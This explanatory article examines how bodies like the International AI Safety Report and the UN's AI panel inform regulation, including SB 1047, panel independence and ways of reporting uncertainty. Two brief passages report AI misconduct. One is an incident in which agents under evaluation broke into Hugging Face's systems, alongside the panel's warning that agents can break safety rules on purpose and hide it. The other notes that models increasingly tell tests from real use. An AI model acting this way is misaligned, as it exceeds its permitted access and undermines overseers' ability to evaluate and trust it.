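# How independent scientific assessments have informed AI regulation

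## Why governments ask scientists to settle conflicting claims about AI

Companies, campaigners and researchers make conflicting claims about AI, and governments that want to regulate it have to act on those claims even though they cannot check most of them. Some governments have asked groups of independent experts to review the research and report what it shows. Such reviews have a long history in fields like ozone and climate, but in AI they date mainly from 2023.

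A 2024 dispute in California shows the problem that independent scientific assessments are meant to solve. The state legislature was debating Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the largest AI models take steps to prevent catastrophic harm. On 7 August, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House Science Committee, wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that the science of AI safety was still in its infancy and that there was little evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties (House Science Committee, 2024). The same day, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to make safety testing necessary. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed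 that California could not wait for a catastrophe but refused to accept a law that was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

### What counts as a scientific assessment

A scientific assessment is a structured review, by a group of experts, of existing research on a question that governments have to decide. The experts collect published results, judge how reliable each one is, and record where the field agrees and disagrees, but do little new research themselves. Most follow a convention called "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which means they state findings that bear on a decision and leave the decision to the government. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, uses that phrase to describe its mandate. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026),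 written under a mandate from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, also makes no policy recommendations.

A test of one model is much narrower. It measures what the model does under particular conditions, for instance whether it can answer questions that would help someone build a biological weapon. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, explain why such a result rarely settles a policy question. Changing the wording of a prompt can shift a score considerably, nobody can list in advance all the ways a model might do harm, and the UK's testing institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes may still be harmless, because answering biology questions is very different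 from helping a novice in a laboratory. Judging the risk from a model that passes also requires evidence about what novices find hard and what materials they can get.

Lobbyists have a stake in the outcome and select facts that favour their position, though those facts may well be true. On 21 August 2024 OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose SB 1047, while Anthropic (2024), a company in the same business with much the same technical knowledge, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. OpenAI's strategy chief warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had already told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Bengio and colleagues replied in their letter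 that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train, and that no large company would abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over basic safety checks. A legislator has no ready way to check these forecasts of what firms would do.

The professors' letter was also advocacy, even though scientists wrote it, because it asked politicians to support a particular bill. Yoshua Bengio, who signed it, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, but that report endorses no bill, and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations review its draft. Legislators could not have simply deferred to eminent scientists, because eminent scientists disagreed. In *Fortune* that same month, Bengio (2024) publicly disagreed about SB 1047 with Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, while expressing enormous respect for her work.

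An ethics opinion answers a question about what people ought to do or accept, such as whether a school may let software grade essays. Research can inform the answer but will not settle it. Scientific assessments constantly face this limit, because experts can estimate how likely a harm is and how sure they are of the estimate, but they have no special authority on how much of that harm a society should tolerate.

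### The systems under dispute

A general-purpose AI model can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images and operating a computer, unlike older systems, which did a single job. Developers train it with an automatic procedure that runs through a very large set of examples and adjusts the connections inside the model to improve its outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal, using tools and with little human involvement, for example by writing a program, running it and fixing the errors.

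Training compute matters in law because officials can establish it before anyone has tested the model. Scholefield and colleagues argue that larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, which can bring greater risk, and that regulators can detect and count computing power because it is a physical resource with a concentrated supply chain. A compute threshold therefore serves as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and treats general-purpose models above it as carrying systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. SB 1047 would have started at 10^26, ten times as much, and California law now uses that figure to define a frontier model.

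The link between compute and danger is only a pattern researchers have observed, and it may be weakening. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Bengio and colleagues also report that recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from letting them compute for longer before they answer, neither of which is covered by a threshold that counts only initial training.

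### The evidence dilemma

In the international report, Bengio and colleagues describe the regulator's position as an evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work or that do harm. If it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave people exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the evidence dilemma slightly differently. In its version, officials who wait for the evidence they need may find that the chance to act has passed.

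The UN panel's wording leaves out the downside of acting early, on which Lofgren based much of her case. She objected that SB 1047 would tie developers' liability to guidance and standardised tests that did not yet exist. The professors stressed the danger of delay because they thought some catastrophic risks could emerge within years. Newsom accepted parts of both arguments. The dispute seems to have been less about any one finding than about whether it would be worse to act too early or too late, which the two-sided version of the dilemma captures better.

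Scientific assessment cannot resolve the dilemma, because experts can only review existing research. But legislators can use an assessment to learn what kind of evidence supports each claim. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while the case for risks from future capabilities depends more on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A legislature that knows this can use data to write a law on deepfakes, and can still choose to legislate against future risks knowing that it is relying on judgement.

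### From claim to rule

A disputed claim has to go through about seven steps before it affects a binding rule, and the process can fail at any of them.

1. A government asks a question. It may ask one that is too broad, or one that interests scientists but has no bearing on the law. In Newsom's account the key question about SB 1047 was whether a model's size and cost are a good guide to its danger, which a general survey of AI risks might never address. Scope matters as well: the 2026 international report omits bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered.
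2. Somebody chooses the experts. If they lean one way, or depend on the firms they are assessing, the losing side has a reason to dismiss the result.
3. The experts synthesise the research. The studies they need may not exist, or developers may be keeping the relevant data to themselves. Pressure to agree can also produce wording that hides a real dispute.
4. They deliver the findings to people who can use them. Timing counts for a great deal here. Cash and Clark (2001), in *From science to policy*, note that the 1985 ozone assessment came out when the main parties to a future ozone convention were looking for an authoritative one.
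5. An official needs a legal hook, meaning a provision that requires or allows somebody to act on the findings. Without it a government can welcome a report and do nothing.
6. Lawmakers turn the findings into a rule. Findings come in degrees and rules need a line, which may fall in the wrong place. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 was of this kind, because he thought that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered.
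7. Somebody revises the rule as the evidence changes. If nobody has that job, the rule goes stale.

The last step is unusually hard in AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the true length is three to eight times the figure in an annual report by the time the next edition appears. Legislators have recognized this difficulty. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the EU AI Act, SB 1047 and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI each assigned an agency to update the compute threshold, and some researchers want a review every couple of months.

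The commissioned review does not always come before the bill. In California, according to the State Senate, Governor Newsom convened a working group on frontier models in September 2024, after he vetoed the bill. Other governments have set up similar bodies, but few of these have a legal provision to work with.

| Body | Founder | Size | Output | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit | Over 30 writers, over 100 experts in all | Yearly report since January 2025 | None |
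| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly, 2025 | 40 members | Yearly report and shorter thematic briefs | None |
| Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models | Governor Newsom, 2024 | Three leaders and a team of contributors | One report, 2025 | None |
| EU scientific panel of independent experts | European Commission, under the AI Act | Up to 60 experts | Advice to the EU's AI Office | Can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning about a model |
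| UK AI Security Institute | UK government, 2023 | Permanent government staff | Model tests and research; secretariat for the international report | None; tests by agreement with developers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US Commerce Department, 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | Permanent government staff | Model tests and technical guidance | None; tests by agreement with developers |

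### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

A scientific body with no power to compel governments has to persuade them. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues proposed the most widely used account of when this works. They argued that scientific information is more likely to influence action when its producers increase its credibility, salience and legitimacy together. Credibility is whether the science is sound, salience is whether it answers the decision-maker's question, and legitimacy is whether those affected regard the process as fair. Audiences judge all three for themselves, so they can reach different conclusions about the same report.

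*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), the working paper behind the article, gives examples of problems with all three qualities. The Global Biodiversity Assessment lacked salience because it addressed questions that held little interest for its intended readers, the parties to the biodiversity convention, who largely ignored it. People who cannot check the science judge it by who did it and how. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had trouble with legitimacy in its early years, when participants from developing countries began to question why so few of their scientists and perspectives were included. The credibility example concerns an aquifer under the US Great Plains. A state geological survey can produce a peer-reviewed assessment that state officials trust, but local landowners will still doubt it because they think the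 geologists do not understand conditions on their land.

Strength in two of the qualities does not make up for a serious lack of the third. *When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough*, a study of the World Health Organization's decisions on two preventive malaria treatments, reached a similar conclusion. Technically good evidence did not secure agreement even within a committee of specialists, who also cared whether the evidence was relevant and the process was sound. Both works rest on case studies, and their reasoning risks being circular, since one can nearly always find a missing quality in a report that failed. Cash and colleagues admit that they have no formula for balancing the three qualities.

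Balancing the three qualities is difficult because they can conflict. When officials help frame the questions, the answers are more useful to them, but the science also looks political. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes this tension in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, governments help set the questions and approve the summaries, while scientists remain in charge of the evidence. Climate assessments take six to seven years and biodiversity assessments about three, which leaves time for extensive review. The UN's AI panel controls its own text and reports every year, so outside scientists have far less time to check each report.

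## Who writes the assessments and how they are kept independent

Two groups now write international assessments of AI for governments, and their founders protected the authors' independence in different ways. One government funds the International AI Safety Report and many governments comment on it, but a single scientist takes final responsibility for it. The 40 members of the UN panel share responsibility for their text, and no government has a say over it.

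### The International AI Safety Report

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair a report on what researchers knew about advanced AI. The other governments present agreed to support the work, according to *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK to Chair the "State of the Science" Report*, from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

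The commentator Peter Kahl points out in *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026) that the chair has authority over the report's scope and the choice of writers and senior advisers. More than 30 people wrote the second edition. Most work at universities, think tanks or non-profit research groups, and none listed an AI developer as an employer. They sent early drafts to specialists in each subject and then a combined draft to a wider group of readers.

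Governments commented at that second stage through an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the EU and the UN. Bengio and colleagues describe the nominees' contribution as "technical feedback only". Senior researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu also advised on the draft, as did about 30 civil society groups and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers then decided which comments to use. None of the advisers could block a sentence, and the chair took "ultimate responsibility" for the report.

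The team follows rules that Britain published in February 2024, before the interim version came out. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice that summarises the rules, the team should explain where and why experts disagree and try to reach consensus. If they cannot agree, they can note dissenting views in the text.

The weak point of this design is its dependence on Britain. Staff from the UK AI Security Institute and Mila make up the secretariat, and the Crown owns the copyright. The ministry responsible also awarded Mila £720,000, without competitive bidding, to recruit the experts for the second edition, according to a contract notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025). The institute tests AI models itself, so it has an interest in the report's conclusions about testing. The writers nevertheless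 reported in 2026 that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. This suggests they were free to write things the institute might not have liked, although the institute could also cite the finding to request a bigger budget.

### The UN panel

A temporary advisory body to the UN Secretary-General proposed a standing scientific panel on AI, and governments accepted the idea in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the details, which *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (The Global Observatory, 2025) calls an "arduous process". Negotiators went from the *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (United Nations, 2025) in February to a fourth revised draft dated 17 July (United Nations, 2025). The General Assembly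 adopted the final text by consensus on 26 August 2025, as resolution 79/325.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or an employer. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel's remit excludes military AI.

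The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* offered no pay, but more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered it in the autumn of 2025, according to the UN's *FAQ*. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, António Guterres explained that three UN bodies then reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres put forward a single list of 40 names, and the Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The same three bodies now staff the secretariat. The UN has therefore had considerable influence over who sits on the panel, whatever the limits on its role afterwards.

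The panel is also less geographically balanced than its members' nationalities suggest. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists only two people under the United States, the maximum for any country, but at least seven members work at American universities or companies. The members from Senegal, Iran and Saint Kitts and Nevis hold posts at American universities, while the Egyptian member teaches in Zurich and the Nigerian member in Canada. They may know conditions in their home countries very well, but the limit on nationality still allows institutions in a few rich countries to employ a large share of the panel.

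The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI worked much faster than the Safety Report's team. Its members first met on 3 March and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa told a United Nations press conference that they had written it in about a month and a half. The panel presented the report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, whereas Bengio's team had consulted such experts before publishing.

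Each panel member has formally promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. United Nations University staff help with drafting and answer to the panel on content. The UN does not review or approve the findings.

### Rules that the resolution left open

The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated, and to keep doing so if appointed, but it does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. It also does not explain how members should settle disagreements, who should check their drafts, or when someone with a conflict of interest should stand aside. Governments could not agree on fuller principles and settled for a vague text, according to Tony Oweke's account for the Council on Foreign Relations.

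Britain's delegate urged the members of the UN's artificial intelligence panel, on the day they were appointed, to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), a UN summary of the debate.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI does not appear to have published rules of procedure or a conflict-of-interest policy. Its website had no page for either on the day it released its preliminary report. A week later, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticized the panel for publishing no declarations of members' interests and no method for reaching conclusions when members disagree. Virginia Dignum had herself sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel.

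The missing rules make it hard to know what the panel's agreement means. Ressa described the preliminary report as "the minimum we all agree on". According to its disclaimer, the report represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. These are different standards, because every member could endorse all of a text that contained only the minimum they agreed on.

The panel's funding raises a similar problem. The resolution gave the panel no new budget and invited voluntary contributions, which came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. The panel names these donors, but Tucker and colleagues found no statement of the amounts or conditions. In September the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the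 panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties do not show that anybody changed a finding, but they give readers reason to ask who checks for donor influence.

Kahl reports that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal, where a member takes no part in a particular piece of work. He cites the panel as an example of how to do this well. However, outsiders cannot tell which members have recused themselves or from which work.

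Other scientific bodies vary in how much they disclose. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database, and that the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. At the IPCC, a standing committee reviews the declarations in confidence. Experts on the EU's own AI panel must publish theirs, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Tucker and colleagues ask the UN panel to publish every member's interests, which is more than the IPCC does. A committee with written recusal rules, like the IPCC's, would be a smaller step and address much of the complaint.

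The Safety Report has been more open about its procedures, but not about conflicts of interest. British officials assessed possible conflicts before giving Mila the contract, as procurement law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law requires only confirmation that officials had done one.

### The dispute over a channel for governments

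Governments readily agreed to protect the UN panel from technology companies, but they disagreed about whether to protect it from government influence. Developing countries, negotiating as a bloc, wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a limited link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. According to Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, richer states "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. He is not a neutral witness, but he also treats political interference as a real danger.

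The richer states got most of what they wanted. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. It also lets the co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views, but the panel does not have to act on them. When the Assembly adopted the text, the developing countries' spokesman warned that their "considerable flexibility" did not mean they had given up their core priorities, such as meaningful participation in AI processes. The EU welcomed the outcome and stressed the panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

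Both sides could cite the IPCC and IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity. In each, a plenary of all member states decides the rules of procedure, including the conflict-of-interest policy, how experts prepare reports and what roles they have. A smaller group called a bureau administers those rules. The UN panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs are the equivalent of a bureau, but the panel has no plenary, so they must both write the rules and apply them.

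A plenary helps authors defend a report against attack, because they can show that they followed rules every member state had accepted. But governments can also use the plenary to obstruct. Oweke notes that the IPCC has found it increasingly difficult to approve its reports as climate science has become more politicised.

The negotiators could have let governments set the panel's rules on conflicts of interest, review and voting at the start but given them no part in its findings. As Oweke describes it, the developing countries' request was closer to this than to line-by-line approval of a text. The richer states refused any channel for government input, which prevented political editing but also left the panel without procedures that governments had endorsed.

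Negotiators were also wary of the UN's offices. Several have mandates on AI and compete for a shrinking pool of donations, which gives them a reason to steer an influential panel. According to Oweke, governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, and did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat. The resolution therefore called for support from across the UN system. In practice, the head of that office coordinates the secretariat, whose duties include "other substantive support" when the panel requests it. Tucker and colleagues want the office, which has its own policy aims, to be kept firmly separate from the scientific work.

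Governments also kept the power to close the panel. The General Assembly can decide whether to continue its mandate at a review scheduled for 2027, the same year the United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report. Nobody can order the members to change the report, but they will know that its readers may soon vote on whether the panel continues.

### Company employees and company evidence

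Four of the 40 members work mainly at large American technology firms, by Oweke's count. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. The count understates the panel's commercial ties. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI models, and Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, though he now directs a Chinese research laboratory. The limit of two members per affiliation stops any one firm from dominating, but it does not limit how many members come from industry as a whole.

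There is a good case for including people with industry experience. Only a handful of companies have trained frontier models, and they do not publish everything they learn. A panel of only academics would be judging work that most of them had never done. Somebody who has run a large research team can warn colleagues that a benchmark score means less than it seems to, or that a safeguard would fail in a real product.

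How much these members can contribute depends on what their employers let them say. They presumably owe their firms confidentiality, which would limit them most on unpublished results, where the panel most needs help. Oweke adds that critics have accused some of these firms of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. The Safety Report's team instead gets technical corrections from companies by asking them to comment on a draft that other people control, which seems safer for the text. But under the UN's arrangement, companies will find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome finding as ignorant, because industry researchers will have helped to produce it.

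The panel's first thematic brief, in September 2026, was an early test of its independence. It dealt with an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The members warned that agents trained with today's methods can develop their own goals, break safety rules on purpose and hide what they have done, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). A panel controlled by the industry would be unlikely to have written that. However, no member lists a post at OpenAI, and Google DeepMind and Meta compete with it. A conflict of interest can make an expert too harsh on a rival as easily as too kind to an employer, and a recusal policy would need to cover both.

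Even without the four members, the panel would not be independent of industry, because so much of the evidence comes from companies. They also fund a large share of AI research, which Oweke thinks tilts the field towards commercial uses and away from the effects on society. The preliminary report's sources include Anthropic's technical report on its Claude Mythos Preview model and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel criticises developers for assessing their own systems but relies on developers' evidence without explaining how it accounts for where that evidence came from.

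One of their examples, the doubling time for the length of AI agents' tasks, is weak because that figure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests models, rather than from a developer. The general complaint still holds, and the panel could address much of it with little effort by stating beside each important finding who produced the data and whether anyone independent had repeated the work.

### One scientist at the head of both

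Bengio chaired the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. He also sits on the EU's scientific panel and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. His two international posts may have formally overlapped only briefly. His last documented term at the Safety Report ended on 31 March 2026, four weeks after the UN panel elected him, and Kahl found no record of a renewal. He still led the work on both assessments that governments received in 2026.

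Kahl objects that each institution checks its own decision and none has shown that it looked at how Bengio's roles interact. The objection is not about Bengio's honesty. Kahl's example comes from Britain, where Bengio joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the AI Security Institute. The fund later awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, for a project he leads. Ministers told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, which addresses the most serious concern, but they did not answer a question about what interests the board's members had declared. The AI Security Institute also provides staff for the Safety Report's secretariat.

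His influence on the choice of topics is harder to assess. Tucker and colleagues observe that the UN's preliminary report gives the most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some of the panel's best-known members study, and covers the everyday harms of existing systems in less depth. Eryk Salvaggio makes a related criticism in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), arguing that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, so policymakers may lose sight of who is responsible.

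However, the panel wrote at some length about children, human rights and languages in which AI works poorly, and it plans briefs on child safety and the environment. Its first brief was on loss of control, the subject most closely associated with Bengio, but a real incident had just made that subject urgent. The panel has not published a method for choosing topics, so outsiders cannot tell how much Bengio influenced the choice.

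The best reply to the objection is that a co-chair of the UN panel cannot dictate its findings. Forty members elected Bengio, and he shares the post with Ressa, whose main concern is disinformation. The panel's text needs broad agreement. Bengio has also kept the panel away from policy advice. When asked at the July press conference why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release, he said that recommendations would make its work "very politicized". That matters because he has campaigned for particular laws in his own name. The argument that a chair cannot dictate the findings is less convincing for the Safety Report, whose chair had much more control over the scope, the writers and the final text. Its team did narrow the second edition to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN panel, which reduces duplication.

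The two assessments are still not independent of each other. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who sit on the UN panel, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. The UN panel also cites that report, including on the evidence dilemma and for the claim that AI capabilities are still improving across important fields. A legislator who finds the same warning in both should therefore give it less weight than two independent opinions.

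## How uncertain and fast-changing evidence is reported

Experts who disagree can still give ministers useful advice if they state how likely an outcome is and how good the evidence for that estimate is. Climate scientists do this with a fixed vocabulary, and governments approve the wording of the most widely read pages of their reports. The two international AI assessments use no fixed vocabulary, and governments do not approve their wording. This allows faster publication but makes it harder for readers to tell how certain the findings are.

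### The IPCC's scale and approval sessions

The IPCC ties ten terms to ranges of probability, in guidance that it issued to its authors in 2010.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
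| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors rate their confidence in a finding separately from its probability, on a five-point scale from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how consistent it is. They normally give a probability only when their confidence is high. This helps a minister distinguish a well-supported estimate of a 50% chance from a question on which experts have little evidence.

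The scale also lets readers follow a finding from one edition to the next. In 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. It raised that to very likely in 2007, and in 2013 it said human influence was extremely likely to be the dominant cause. In 2021 it dropped the probability and called human influence on the climate unequivocal.

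IPCC authors make such judgements through discussion rather than voting. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), they meet repeatedly and argue until they reach a reasoned agreement. If they cannot agree, the calibrated terms let them report the uncertainty without forcing a consensus, and they may set out rival interpretations. However, when David Budescu and colleagues tested the terms on readers in 24 countries in 2014, people took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the percentages beside the words helped.

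Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They propose changes, and each sentence is approved only when nobody objects. The scientists attend and can refuse changes that the underlying chapters do not support. Governments accept those chapters as a whole, without editing them.

The main benefit of the procedure is that a government will find it awkward, in a later negotiation, to dispute a sentence it has approved. The drawback is that delegates can remove true statements. At a session in Berlin in 2014, some governments feared how negotiators would use figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, so delegates cut them from the summary on reducing emissions. The material remained in the longer report, which far fewer people read.

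### Scenarios, forecasts and "broad consensus"

The AI assessments convey uncertainty mostly in prose. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, some experts in the first International AI Safety Report considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm would be severe. This describes the disagreement honestly but does not show how many experts hold each view, so a minister can quote whichever one suits the government.

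For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues worked with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, on four scenarios for AI in 2030. If progress stalls, AI systems will do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help. If it slows, they will be useful assistants. If it continues at the recent pace, they will be able to finish many professional tasks that take a person a month. If it accelerates, they will match or surpass people at cognitive work generally. Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but give none a probability, because they found little expert agreement on which was most likely.

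Scenarios of this kind are useful for testing a proposed law. Officials can check whether it would make sense in each of the four scenarios, and drop it if it works in only one. The scenarios are much less useful for deciding how much money or political effort to put into preparing for any one of them.

Forecasts are better for that, and the 2026 report includes some. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon compress six years of AI progress into two. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records. A minister can use estimates that differ in this way, because both groups thought the outcome was unlikely but not negligible.

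Readers can also check a numerical forecast against later results, whereas no result could disprove a statement that progress might continue. The 2026 report gave experts' forecast of an even chance that AI would score 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test. Five months later the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported a top score of 88% on a set that included harder problems, which showed that the experts had expected too little.

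AI researchers rarely give probabilities for the gravest risks. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, estimate how often each part breaks, and combine the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems work in open-ended settings where nobody can list the failures in advance. Researchers therefore use narratives and scenarios instead, which makes it hard to compare risks or set a threshold. If they gave percentages as the IPCC does, the figures would often be little more than expert opinion. However, the IPCC's confidence ratings don't require probabilities, and either AI team could adopt them now.

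The UN panel's "broad consensus" is less informative because it applies to the whole text. Readers cannot tell which findings all 40 members support and which ones several doubt. The panel's consensus may also differ from the field's. Bommasani, who wrote before the panel existed, treated synthesising evidence and forming a consensus as separate jobs. He thought the International AI Safety Report should only synthesise evidence, and that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, should organise efforts to reach a consensus.

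The panel lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including whether AI's effects on individual tasks will add up to economy-wide gains and how much AI raises the risk of deliberately caused pandemics. It gives the range of published forecasts for economic growth, from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. It also reports that experts disagree mainly about how labour markets will absorb AI, and much less about whether AI will advance.

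### One finding in three editions

Both teams relied on the same measure of how much AI agents can do alone, and its results changed so fast that each account of them was soon out of date. METR, the non-profit that tests models, times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then gives the tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent is expected to complete with 50% reliability. The 80% horizon is always shorter because it requires greater reliability.

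In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that AI agents could complete tasks that take people about half an hour with an 80% success rate, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At a 50% success rate, the figure was just over two hours. The length of tasks agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months. Bengio and colleagues wrote that if this continued, agents would complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. But the test tasks left out complications of real work, such as incomplete information, and they concluded that reliable automation of long or complex tasks was not yet feasible.

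The report used evidence published before December 2025, so its figures were already old when it came out. By then, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, more than double the figure in the report, though with a wide margin of error. METR (2026) had also just enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228, and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer.

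In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in its executive summary that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, and that agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The summary did not include the current length or a success rate. Most of the four-to-seven-month range probably reflects a real acceleration, since a chart further on shows a doubling time of 6.6 months until October 2024 and 4.6 months after that. Readers of the summary could easily mistake the range for uncertainty about a single rate.

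METR published its latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the working-week figure is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures have usually been, it is about eight times the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 a year earlier. At the seven-month doubling time in the February report, an eightfold rise would have taken 21 months.

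METR also tested the models on work that calls for judgement, and they did much worse. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, like most coding and mathematics, but it is harder to train one this way to choose a research direction.

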